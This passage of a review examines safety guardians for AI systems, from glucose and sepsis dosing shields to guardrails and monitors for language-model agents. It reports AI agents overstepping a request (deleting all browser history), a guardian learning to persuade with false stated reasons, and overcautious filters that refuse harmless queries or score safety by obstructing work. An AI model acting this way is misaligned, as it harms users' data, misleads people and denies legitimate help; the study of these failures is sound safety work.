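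The researchers then ran a trial on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the time between decisions varied from ten minutes to two hours. They trained three offline algorithms on the original records and on versions with regular time steps. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the policy that generated the data, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records.

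Off-policy evaluation did not reveal the problem. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original records, but on records with two-hour or four-hour steps it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. This matters because, of 50 medical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had resampled their data into regular steps and 45 had evaluated their policies only on historical records. Only three had tested a policy prospectively in people.

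The simulation probably exaggerates the effect for sepsis. Its decisions came at random times unrelated to the patient's condition, and about 65 minutes apart on average, so a four-hour step combined three or four of them. Frost and colleagues also tested only algorithms that learn without a model of the patient, whereas OGSRL and CORMPO use one. But a guardian based on data coverage has no protection against this kind of error, because it will treat a reversed cause and effect as familiar if it is common in the processed records.

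Shorter time steps may help. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared several lengths and found that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable policies overall, although the pattern depended on the learning setup.

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original timing and discounting by the actual time between decisions. If γ is 0.99 per ten minutes, the algorithm multiplies the value of the next state by 0.99 after a ten-minute interval and by 0.89 after two hours. Only one of the 50 studies they reviewed explicitly modelled irregular timing.

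## Do guardians make treatment recommendations safer?

OGSRL and CORMPO use their guardians only while training a policy on records. A guardian can also check each recommendation as the policy makes it, using the patient's latest measurements. Researchers have mostly tried this on simulated patients, where they can run the same policy with and without the guardian.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied this question for diabetes in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and people with type 2 respond poorly to insulin. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which does damage over years, while too much can push glucose dangerously low within hours.

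Kwon and colleagues' simulator contains ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can be simulated with type 1 diabetes and an insulin pump, or with type 2 diabetes, with or without a pump. Every five minutes the policy can recommend a meal or a *bolus*, an extra dose of insulin on top of any steady background supply. The simulator itself rejects some recommendations, such as a bolus when glucose is already low or a second bolus within an hour, so even the policies they call unshielded had a basic guardian.

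### What happens with unfamiliar patients?

Kwon and colleagues trained policies with eight algorithms that all try to keep the average cost within a limit. They trained each policy on a single patient in its age group, then tested it for a simulated week on the other nine, whose bodies absorb and respond to insulin differently. The main measure was *time in range*, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (3.9 to 10 millimoles per litre).

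The first two columns of figures show time in range without a shield. The last three show how many percentage points a predictive shield added for the unfamiliar patients.

| Algorithm | Training patients | Unfamiliar patients | Gain, type 1 | Gain, type 2 with pump | Gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.7 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 8.1 | 14.2 | 4.5 |
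| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 6.9 | 12.7 | 0.9 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 7.8 | 8.0 | 11.8 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

On unfamiliar patients, time in the healthy glucose range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for seven of the eight algorithms. A ten-point drop means 2.4 more hours a day outside that range. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, had little room to drop because it never learned to control glucose. This is a severe test because the policies were trained on only one patient, and policies trained on many would probably drop less. But it shows that a policy that meets a safety limit for one patient can violate it for another.

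### A shield that predicts glucose

The predictive shield works at the moment of each recommendation. Its main rules depend on the patient's current glucose:

1. Below 60 milligrams per decilitre, it strongly favours a 15-gram dose of carbohydrate and discourages insulin.
2. From 60 up to 80, it makes no predictions, because small errors there had led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.
3. At 80 or above, it takes the actor's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every meal size and predicts glucose over the next two hours. It then penalises any pair that would take glucose below 80 or above an upper limit.

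The predictor is a neural network that has learned several typical patterns of glucose change. For each patient, it finds the mixture of these patterns that best fits recent readings, so it can adapt to a new patient without retraining.

The shield makes risky actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. It subtracts a fixed penalty from the logarithm of a risky action's probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With a penalty of 5, a risky action that the actor would have chosen 90% of the time still has a 6% chance of being chosen. With a penalty of 10, the chance is 0.04%.

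The shield's lower limit of 80 is 10 above the medical limit of 70. With this margin, Kwon and colleagues prove that an action that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 or above with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an upper bound on the probability that the predictor overestimates glucose by more than 10 at any point in the two hours.

How well this protects patients depends on the predictor's accuracy. In the main accuracy test, its average error was 2.8 milligrams per decilitre, well within the margin of 10. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1. For those children, a predicted low of 82 could easily turn out to be 52, so the margin gives them little protection.

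The shield still helped in practice. In the best-known result, for type 2 diabetes with a pump, it raised time in range by 13 to 14 percentage points for two strong algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag, bringing them to 95% and 93%. Averaged over all three patient groups, the same two algorithms gained about 8 and 9 points. The average gain across all eight algorithms was 4.5 points for type 1, 7.8 for type 2 with a pump and 4.4 for type 2 without one.

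Kwon and colleagues also simulated patients who ignored some of the advice. These tests pooled all three kinds of diabetes, and the shield's gains were smaller even when patients followed every recommendation, at 3.5 points for CPO and 5.6 for PPO-Lag. When patients followed only half of the recommendations, the gains were 3.6 and 5.0 points. The shield therefore seems to help even when compliance is poor, although blood sugar control was worse overall.

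The shield helped PCPO little because it has no full fallback policy. Except in an emergency, it can only choose among the actor's own proposals, and PCPO's were rarely good. The predictor may also have had an advantage over the actors, since Kwon and colleagues trained it on data from each whole age group but trained each actor on one patient. The predictor also cannot anticipate unannounced meals or the effect of sudden stress.

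### Why fixed rules made glucose swing

Kwon and colleagues compared the predictive shield with a simpler one based on features of commercial insulin pumps. It has three rules:

- below 70, give carbohydrate and block insulin;
- below 100 and falling, block insulin;
- above 250, give insulin, unless a lot of earlier insulin is still active.

Together, the rules can make glucose swing between high and low because insulin and food take a long time to act, even though each rule looks sensible by itself. Suppose glucose reaches 260 after a meal. The shield forces a dose of insulin, which keeps working after glucose has returned to normal. Glucose drops below 70, so the shield gives carbohydrate and blocks insulin. Glucose then rises again, and the cycle can repeat. The rules use only the current reading, its direction and a rough count of active insulin, so they react to each swing after it has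 started.

These are the results for PPO-Lag on type 1 diabetes, from detailed tables that differ slightly from the main ones:

| | No shield | Fixed rules | Predictive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 78.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| Low-glucose events | 13.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| High-glucose events | 2.0% | 14.2% | 2.4% |
| Variability (standard deviation as a share of the mean) | 31.8% | 39.8% | 28.7% |

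The greater variability fits the explanation that glucose swung back and forth. But under the fixed rules, low readings became much rarer and high readings became seven times as common, so most of the harm probably came from blocking insulin and giving carbohydrate too readily.

The fixed rules were often better at preventing low glucose, which is the more urgent danger. With CPO on type 1 diabetes, low-glucose events fell from 12.4% to 1.8% under the fixed rules and to 5.5% under the predictive shield. A patient prone to severe lows might reasonably accept some high readings to avoid them. The comparison also favoured the predictive shield somewhat, because Kwon and colleagues chose its penalty separately for each algorithm. Better-chosen fixed rules might have narrowed the gap.

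The PPO-Lag tests took 434 seconds to run with the predictive shield, 32 with the fixed rules and 11 with neither. The extra time hardly matters when the policy makes one decision every five minutes.

### Does obeying the guidelines make patients safer?

Doctors have written guidelines for treating sepsis that a filter can enforce. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) combines such a filter with a learning method, CPQ-IQL, which penalises treatments that break any of four rules from the 2021 guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort to improve sepsis care. The filter then checks each recommendation against clinical guidelines before it takes effect.

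They tested the system on ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from the MIMIC-III records. Without the filter, CPQ-IQL broke the rules 22.88% of the time, less often than any method they compared it with. With the filter, the rate fell to 0.41%. Zhang and Mi call this a 97.2% reduction, but the two rates give:

(22.88 − 0.41) / 22.88 = 98.2%

The slip is small and understates the reduction. A more serious concern is that the reduction may show only that the program works as designed, not that patients do better. Zhang and Mi describe both the filter and the score as based on clinical guidelines. If the score counts violations of the same four rules that the filter enforces, any working filter would bring the rate close to zero.

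The filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions, close to the share that had broken a rule, which suggests that it seldom changed treatments that already complied. Training with penalties was a poor substitute for the filter, since it still left about one decision in five to correct.

A rule-based filter also needs maintenance. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Surviving Sepsis Campaign 2026 Guideline Update* (2026), the campaign has since replaced the 2021 guidelines with an edition of 129 statements, 46 of them new. A hospital would have to check whether the filter's rules still match current advice.

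### The hazards of the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is an influential reinforcement learning system from 2018 that recommends fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* reports that a safety review found it had no fixed rules against obviously dangerous decisions. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, then used expert opinion and earlier research to define four such decisions. In 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III, they counted how often situations arose where each decision would be hazardous, and how often doctors had made it anyway.

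| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Doctors made this decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressors and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum dose of vasopressors, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little blood volume | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum dose of fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

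The original AI Clinician made fewer of these decisions than doctors in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. In total, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original system made 20,079, and the retrained one made 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors.

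The improvement is real but small, even though the designers knew exactly which decisions they wanted to prevent. A filter that blocked those four decisions would have cut the total to zero.

A strict filter might itself do harm, though. Some of the 21,489 "unsafe" decisions were probably good ones, and blocking them all would raise false alarms. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, perhaps because they judged treatment unnecessary. Some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need a high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues also point out that there is no agreed threshold for blood pressure that is too low or too high.

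### Checking a policy before anyone uses it

Designers can also examine a policy in advance with *model checking*, which calculates the exact probability of an outcome in a mathematical model instead of estimating it from trial runs. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this method to the ICU-Sepsis simulator, which groups patients into 716 conditions and offers 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

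In a toy example from the paper, one treatment gives a 30% chance of immediate survival and a 70% chance of moving to a second state, from which 80% survive. The probability of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%. Another treatment gives a 40% chance of reaching the second state and a 60% chance of death, so the probability of survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. A program can repeat this calculation for every state and treatment to find the best and worst possible results.

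In the ICU-Sepsis simulator, 87.5% of patients survive under the best possible policy and 63.3% under the worst. Zhang and Mi report 78.4% survival for CPQ-IQL on the same simulator, about 9 points below the maximum. Whatever the treatment, at least 53% of simulated patients will have low blood pressure at some point.

Gross also trained a neural network to choose treatments. It first imitated the best policy that the model checker had found, then practised under a shield that replaced every action that was not among the best available. The shield therefore enforced the best treatment instead of only blocking harmful ones, which is possible only when the model is small enough to solve exactly. The trained policy reached the maximum survival of 87.5%.

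Gross then removed the network's inputs one at a time and recalculated survival. The amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours mattered most, and a second test ranked it first in 93.4% of states. The policy may therefore have learned to continue or adjust the last dose largely regardless of the patient's condition. Such a policy might give poor advice if a doctor had just given an unusual amount of fluid. The perfect survival score did not reveal this weakness, and a runtime filter that checks only the dose could miss it too.

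The probabilities are exact for the simulator but not for patients. Its data come from one database covering 2001 to 2012, and grouping patients into 716 conditions loses much of the detail a doctor would use. The simulator's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.

### Can doctors catch unsafe advice?

In most proposals a doctor has the final say, which makes the doctor the last guardian. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. A screen then showed advice that the doctors believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had written it. For two of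 the six patients the advice was unsafe, with extreme doses of one or both drugs.

The researchers asked whether the doctors would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. Doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, so they missed about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations and wrongly stopped about 44 of the 152 safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe recommendations in the abstract also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that the senior doctor would usually have rejected these recommendations, but they did not test this.

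"False alarm" may be too harsh a term for some of those 44 cases. The doses the doctors chose for the same patient varied widely, so a doctor could reasonably object to advice that the researchers considered safe.

Advice can also influence doctors who don't follow it. After seeing the screen, the doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of cases. On average, unsafe advice moved the vasopressor dose eight times as far as safe advice did, partly because the unsafe doses were so extreme. The doctors who changed their doses most tended to be those who asked for help. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse also argued against the doctor's decision, and two junior doctors switched from stopping the treatment to accepting it.

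The conditions made mistakes easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody had to hurry, and the doctors knew that the system had never been tested on patients in real time. A third of the advice was unsafe, so they often had reason to be careful. A busy doctor who has seen hundreds of good recommendations might well miss more of the unsafe ones.

### Over-reliance and alarm fatigue

People who work with a usually reliable system may stop looking for evidence that it is wrong, a tendency known as *automation bias*. Designers often hope to counter this by having the system explain its advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tracked the eyes of 19 doctors in the same simulated ward. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations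 compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. The doctors did not look significantly more at the explanations, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were had no clear relation to how much they looked at them.

The opposite problem is *alarm fatigue*, in which staff who hear too many needless alarms start to ignore the important ones too. The risk is particularly high with guardians because dangerous recommendations should be rare. Suppose 10 recommendations in 1,000 are unsafe, and a guardian matches the doctors in the simulation in how often it stops unsafe recommendations and how often it stops safe ones. It would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and about 287 safe ones, so 97% of its alarms would be false.

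The guardians described above would also intervene often. The predictive diabetes shield intervened in about 28% of PPO-Lag's decisions. With a decision every five minutes, that is roughly 80 interventions a day for each patient. At its rate of 21%, the sepsis filter would make about 25 changes a day in a ward of 20 patients, with a decision for each patient every four hours. No doctor or patient could give 80 alerts a day proper attention, so the diabetes shield is practical only if it acts by itself. But then nobody would review each correction, and the shield's mistakes could go unnoticed.

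None of these studies measured alarm fatigue, and the simulated ward study could not have, because each doctor saw only six recommendations. But there is some evidence that medical alerts can do harm. Festor and colleagues cite a warning system for kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes in real use, though they don't attribute this to alarm fatigue.

### Has anyone tried a guarded policy on patients?

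No prospective trial appears to have compared a learned treatment policy with and without a separate guardian. Trials of AI advice on insulin come closest. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on hospital records and used examples of doctors' decisions to keep it within safe states. They then evaluated it in stages, from comparisons with doctors to use in a hospital. Because the safeguard was part of the policy's training, the study doesn't show what a separate guardian would add.

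*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, by Ying and colleagues, describes a larger test, a randomised trial in which a machine-learning system recommended insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of randomised trials, reports that over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time for patients who received the system's recommendations and 73.6% of the time for patients whose doses were chosen by senior specialists. The difference was too small to show that the system was better, but it met the trial's standard for being no worse. None of the patients had a severe episode of high or low glucose.

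The trial provides much stronger evidence than a simulation can, but it tested a system whose advice doctors could review. It compared the system with specialists and did not test whether an automatic guardian made its advice safer.

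## Can the same design guard language models?

A large language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers increasingly connect these models to tools, so the text they write can place an order, delete a file or refer a patient. Researchers call such a model an *agent*. Its mistakes can do harm outside the conversation, as a robot's can, so several research groups have tried to give it a guardian.

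### What counts as a state, an action or a failure?

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe a language model in use with the notation of control engineering:

next state = f(state, action, ξ)

The language model is the actor, and a guardian can check each message or tool call before it takes effect. The state includes the conversation so far, the condition of any tools and anything else that affects what happens next. An action can be a single token, a finished message, a tool call or a whole plan. The symbol ξ stands for everything outside the model's control, such as the user's reply.

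The failure signal is harder to define for language models. One option is to label text as harmful or harmless. Pandya and colleagues argue for measuring outcomes instead. In one of their examples, a shopping assistant must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living, and the safety margin is the difference between the two. The same purchase can then be safe for one user and a failure for another, even if the agent writes the same words.

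Most existing safeguards learn from labelled text. Meta's Llama Guard filter, for example, sorts messages and replies into categories such as hate speech and self-harm so that the system can block them. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested several filters on 3,063 harmful and 5,711 harmless queries. Llama Guard 3 flagged 96% of the harmful queries but also 43% of the harmless ones. WildGuard flagged 89% of the harmful queries and 8% of the harmless ones. Such filters can work for a chatbot, where much of the harm is in the text itself. They are less suitable for an agent that spends money, because the text may not show what the user can afford.

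### A guardian that learns from consequences

Pandya and colleagues' ReGuard, a small language model with about one billion parameters, applies the discounted safety margin described earlier to text. It takes a description of the situation and gives each possible action a score, which estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. It learns these scores from the margin measured in a simulator, but in use it has only the text. The same network serves as both monitor and fallback policy. If the actor's proposal scores above zero, it goes ahead. Otherwise ReGuard writes a replacement, favouring words with high scores.

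Text complicates the training because the world changes only when an action is complete. Suppose a car is 3 metres from an obstacle, and the answer "steer left" will bring it to 2 metres. After the word "steer", the car is still 3 metres away. Pandya and colleagues treat each token as an action but keep the margin at 3 until the model produces the marker that ends its answer. That marker receives the new margin of 2. They apply no discount between the tokens of one answer, so a longer answer doesn't count as a longer delay.

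The model also has 128,256 tokens to choose from, and a learner trained only for safety could easily write gibberish. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty for departing from the original model. That penalty could distort the safety scores, and the monitor depends on whether a score is positive or negative. Pandya and colleagues instead restrict the choice to the original model's most probable tokens, which together make up 90% of its probability. In use, ReGuard adds its safety scores to the original model's token scores to keep the sentences readable.

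### Driving from a written description

The first test was a simulated car moving at constant speed past two round obstacles on a road 3 metres wide. At each step the model read a description of the car's position and surroundings and chose from a short list of steering commands. Each answer was a single token, so this test didn't need the method for longer answers. Pandya and colleagues first let each system drive the whole way:

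| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian given the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained on that guardian's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of a guardian that had the exact position and heading. But training on text took 66 hours on one graphics card instead of one hour. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no training for this task, so their scores are weak evidence of how newer models would perform.

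The two models trained on judgements differed only in the source of the judgements. Those from the guardian with exact information produced a good driver, while those from a language model produced a poor one. Labels can therefore work well if they reflect what eventually happens, but such labels are hard to get without already having a good guardian.

ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its driving. It accepted 99% of safe actions, but it also let through 44% of dangerous ones (a true-positive rate of 0.99 and a true-negative rate of 0.56, where "positive" means safe). An action counted as dangerous if the car failed even when ReGuard's fallback took over immediately afterwards, so an alarm at the next step would usually come too late.

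The monitor was good at predicting whether an ideal driver could still save the car, and it rejected only 1% of the actions from which one could have recovered. But it overestimated what ReGuard's own fallback, which is not an ideal driver, could do. Hsu and colleagues' safety argument requires the guardian's actual fallback to work after every accepted action.

### Why a filter that stops looks safest

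Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to guard three language models of different sizes, without retraining it for each one. They compared it with a filter they had trained on driving data, based on the Llama Guard approach. The filter had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger.

Suppose an actor completes 30 of 100 trips and crashes on the other 70. A filter that stops the simulation just before each crash eliminates the failures, but the actor still completes only 30 trips. A real car can't be removed from the road mid-trip, so somebody has to steer it through the other 70 situations. In the experiment, the filter never raised the success rate above the actor's own, while ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three actors.

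Adding a fallback to the filter barely helped, even when the fallback was the model that had completed 81.9% of trips by itself. The filter had learned from one-step labels, which mark an action as unsafe only if it causes a failure immediately. In the earlier braking example, the car travels at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop. With one-second steps, a one-step label marks holding that speed as unsafe only in the last 20 metres before the lorry. A filter that learned from these labels would hand over to the fallback too late for braking to prevent the crash.

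### Shopping and giving advice

In the second test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout. One cart held seven items worth $469.89, and the agent could remove only five. An unguarded Llama model removed cheap items early and reached checkout with $118.98 of goods, while ReGuard finished with $40.94.

ReGuard met the budget in seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same small model before training. GPT-4o also met it in seven, without special training. With only eight carts, each one changes the result by 12.5 percentage points. The task is easy to solve without a language model, since always removing the most expensive item would meet the budget whenever it could be met. The test shows that a small model can learn to keep to a spending limit from text, but it doesn't show that the task requires a trained guardian.

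The third test used the driving simulation again, with ReGuard advising a driver played by another language model. ReGuard had to write its advice in full sentences, but its prompt already contained the correct steering action. The test therefore measured how well ReGuard could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out what to do.

When ReGuard gave advice only when its monitor flagged a risk, safe arrivals with an ordinary driver rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. It intervened in 62.1% of steps. Another driver followed advice only if it sounded urgent, and ReGuard learned to write messages like "please steer RIGHT immediately". That driver's safe arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, but 57.1% of its trips still failed. The training rewards advice that keeps the car safe even if the stated reasons are false, which could be a problem if the driver were a person.

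### Health questions and hospital paperwork

The medical guardians of 2026 mostly check language, unlike the dosing systems in the previous section. Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, describe a system for answering patients' questions. It has four stages:

1. A small language model sorts the question into one of six risk categories. It can also ask the patient about matters such as pregnancy or the severity of symptoms.
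2. A set of written rules turns the result into instructions, such as not to prescribe medication.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes an answer under those instructions.
4. Two evaluators, both running on another small language model, score the answer from 1 to 5 for clinical risk and for false claims. The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it asks for a rewrite, up to three times, before refusing to answer.

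On 466 difficult questions, the number of answers with a safety violation fell from about 92 (19.7%) to 13 (2.8%). This improvement came from the instructions in the second stage, before the evaluators had checked anything, so it is closer to giving the actor better instructions than to overriding its actions. For questions that asked for a prescription, violations fell from 57.7% to 11.3%.

With the evaluators added, the system rated 98.7% of its answers to these questions as fit for release. This is weak evidence of safety, because the same evaluators scored the answers and controlled which ones were released.

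The definition of a violation was also strict. In the paper's main example, a woman six months pregnant asked whether she could take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini told her to consult her healthcare provider, and added that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of pre-eclampsia but usually advise against high ones. Nasarian and colleagues count this as prescribing and give it a clinical risk of 4 out of 5. The guarded answer left out the dose information and referred her to her doctor or midwife. Some patients would find the first answer more useful. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system may be too cautious with low-risk questions, and they haven't yet had clinicians check its answers.

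*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) covers administrative work, such as arranging a patient's move from hospital to a nursing facility. A language model drafts the referral, and a separate component checks it against human-written rules. The component can approve the draft, ask for a revision, veto it or pass it to a member of staff. If it cannot interpret part of a record with enough confidence, it must ask for a revision or call a person.

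Wu and colleagues call this "actor-critic governance", but their critic doesn't learn, and the actor doesn't learn from it. They deliberately keep the critic out of training so that it can't gradually come to approve unsafe actions. Fixed rules also make decisions easier to reproduce and audit. An actor can still find gaps in fixed rules, as the Road Runner actor did with a Blocker that was no longer learning, but the risk should be lower if the actor isn't trained against them. ClinGuard is a proof of concept that has run on past hospital records, and Wu and colleagues claim no safety benefit for patients.

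### Feedback for agents that use computers

An agent can follow a harmless instruction in a harmful way. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) includes 45 computer tasks that test for this. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history. Deleting all the history is quick and completes the task, but it also destroys records the user didn't mention.

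Their guardrail is a general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with instructions to classify each proposed action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks an action, it explains why, and the actor proposes another. The attempt ends after three rejected proposals in a row. The actor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had these results:

| Result | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 tasks (62.2%) | 28 tasks (62.2%) |
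| Completed unsafely | 17 tasks (37.8%) | 15 tasks (33.3%) |
| Stopped by the guardrail | – | 2 tasks (4.4%) |

The feedback turned one unsafe result into a safe one. The guardrail also stopped one unsafe attempt, and one attempt at a task that the actor had completed safely without it. Feedback can only help after the guardrail detects a problem, which it seldom did here. In a separate test, the guardrail classified 79.9% of 324 actions correctly, including every action from ordinary tasks but only half of the 58 actions from tasks with added hazards. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

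### Advising instead of blocking

Huang and colleagues argue that blocking makes language models refuse too many reasonable requests. Their alternative, GuardAdvisor, classifies the user's query as harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation. The system adds any warning to the query but leaves the response to the language model. GuardAdvisor is not a guardian in the strict sense because it cannot block, correct or replace anything.

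It learned from about 208,000 labelled queries. After supervised learning alone, it recognised 97.8% of harmful queries but only 69.0% of harmless ones. After reinforcement learning on a more varied set of examples, it recognised 86.0% of harmful queries and 95.1% of harmless ones. It therefore raised far fewer false alarms, but the share of harmful queries it missed rose from about 2% to 14%. These misses may matter less if the language model has good safeguards of its own.

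The advice did improve some answers. A judge preferred GPT-4o-mini's answers with the advice in 63% of comparisons on queries with typing errors and other noise, and in 69% on queries that tested honesty about the model's limits. But these queries were all harmless, so the comparison doesn't show whether advice makes a model less likely to help with a harmful request.

The systems described so far get their judgement from different sources:

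| System | Source of its judgement | Response to a problem |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard, Pandya and colleagues | Outcomes in a simulator, including failures | Replaces the action |
| GuardAdvisor, Huang and colleagues | Labelled queries | Adds advice to the query |
| CareGuardAI, Nasarian and colleagues | Written rules and prompted models | Requests a rewrite, then refuses |
| OSGuard's guardrail, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | A prompted model | Requests another action, then stops |
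| ClinGuard, Wu and colleagues | Rules written by people | Requests a revision, vetoes or calls a person |

Only ReGuard learned from failures. The others resemble the guardian design because a separate component checks the actor's work or its input, but results for ReGuard are not evidence that the others work, or vice versa.

### How far does the comparison with robots hold?

Ramnauth and colleagues argue for borrowing from robotics. Harm in a conversation often builds up gradually, even when each reply looks acceptable on its own. A tutoring program may drift towards explanations that are too advanced, or a mental health chatbot may miss signs of danger that appear over several messages. A filter that judges one reply at a time is poorly suited to these problems. Robot engineers have long judged whole sequences of actions, and they avoid relying on one controller to be both capable and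 safe. A separate guardian can protect several actors, as ReGuard did, and its designers can change its rules without retraining the actors.

Ramnauth and colleagues have used this approach in a system called Grounded Observer, in which a second model checks proposed replies against written constraints. They applied it to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming tense situations in schools. They do not claim a formal guarantee, because the system cannot determine a person's state with certainty and social norms are hard to turn into precise tests.

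A robot's guardian can offer a guarantee when it has an accurate model of motion, a measurable safety margin and a fallback that works. These conditions are harder to meet with a language model, which is the main weakness of the comparison. No equation predicts how a distressed person will respond to a message, and it is hard to measure how close a reply came to doing harm. Refusing to answer is not always safe, since the person may need help.

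A language model could supply the missing predictions. *SafePred* (2026) uses one to predict the consequences of a computer agent's actions, and reports better safety, particularly with large models. Its smaller version learned from a larger model's predictions rather than from real failures, so it may repeat the larger model's mistakes.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with four actors in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. A predictor examined proposed actions, and the actor had to revise any that the guardrail blocked. For office tasks, the table gives scores out of 100 for respecting limits on tools and data and for completing the work. For simulated household tasks, it gives the share of tasks that the actor completed with confirmed safety.

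| Actor | Office safety, without → with guardrail | Office completion | Household safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail improved safety for all four actors in the office tasks, but safe completion in the household tasks rose for only one. With the guardrail, the models also had to process about six times as much text in the office tasks and three times as much in the household tasks. When the actors could consult the predictor but were free to ignore it, office safety rose for two and fell for the other two.

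Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the content of the predictions mattered by inverting those given to Qwen3.5-27B. Its safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the real predictions, but its completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score can come from obstructing the agent's work.

Accurate information about the next step was not enough either. Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the system and reported the actual result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the tasks. The language models also tended to miss more risks when they forecast further ahead. Both results fit the driving experiment, where warnings based on one-step labels came too late.

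These results are evidence against guardrails that ask a language model to imagine the future, but they don't cover a guardian that has learned a long-term safety value from outcomes, as ReGuard did. Such a guardian needs a simulator and an automatic way to detect failure, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge are missing for many kinds of agent. Computer use may be among the easier cases for meeting these needs. The OSGuard tasks run on test machines where mistakes do no harm, and a program checks afterwards whether the agent damaged files, permissions or settings. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan used these checks only to score agents, but the checks could also provide failure signals for training a guardian.

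## When does a guardian fail or give false assurance?

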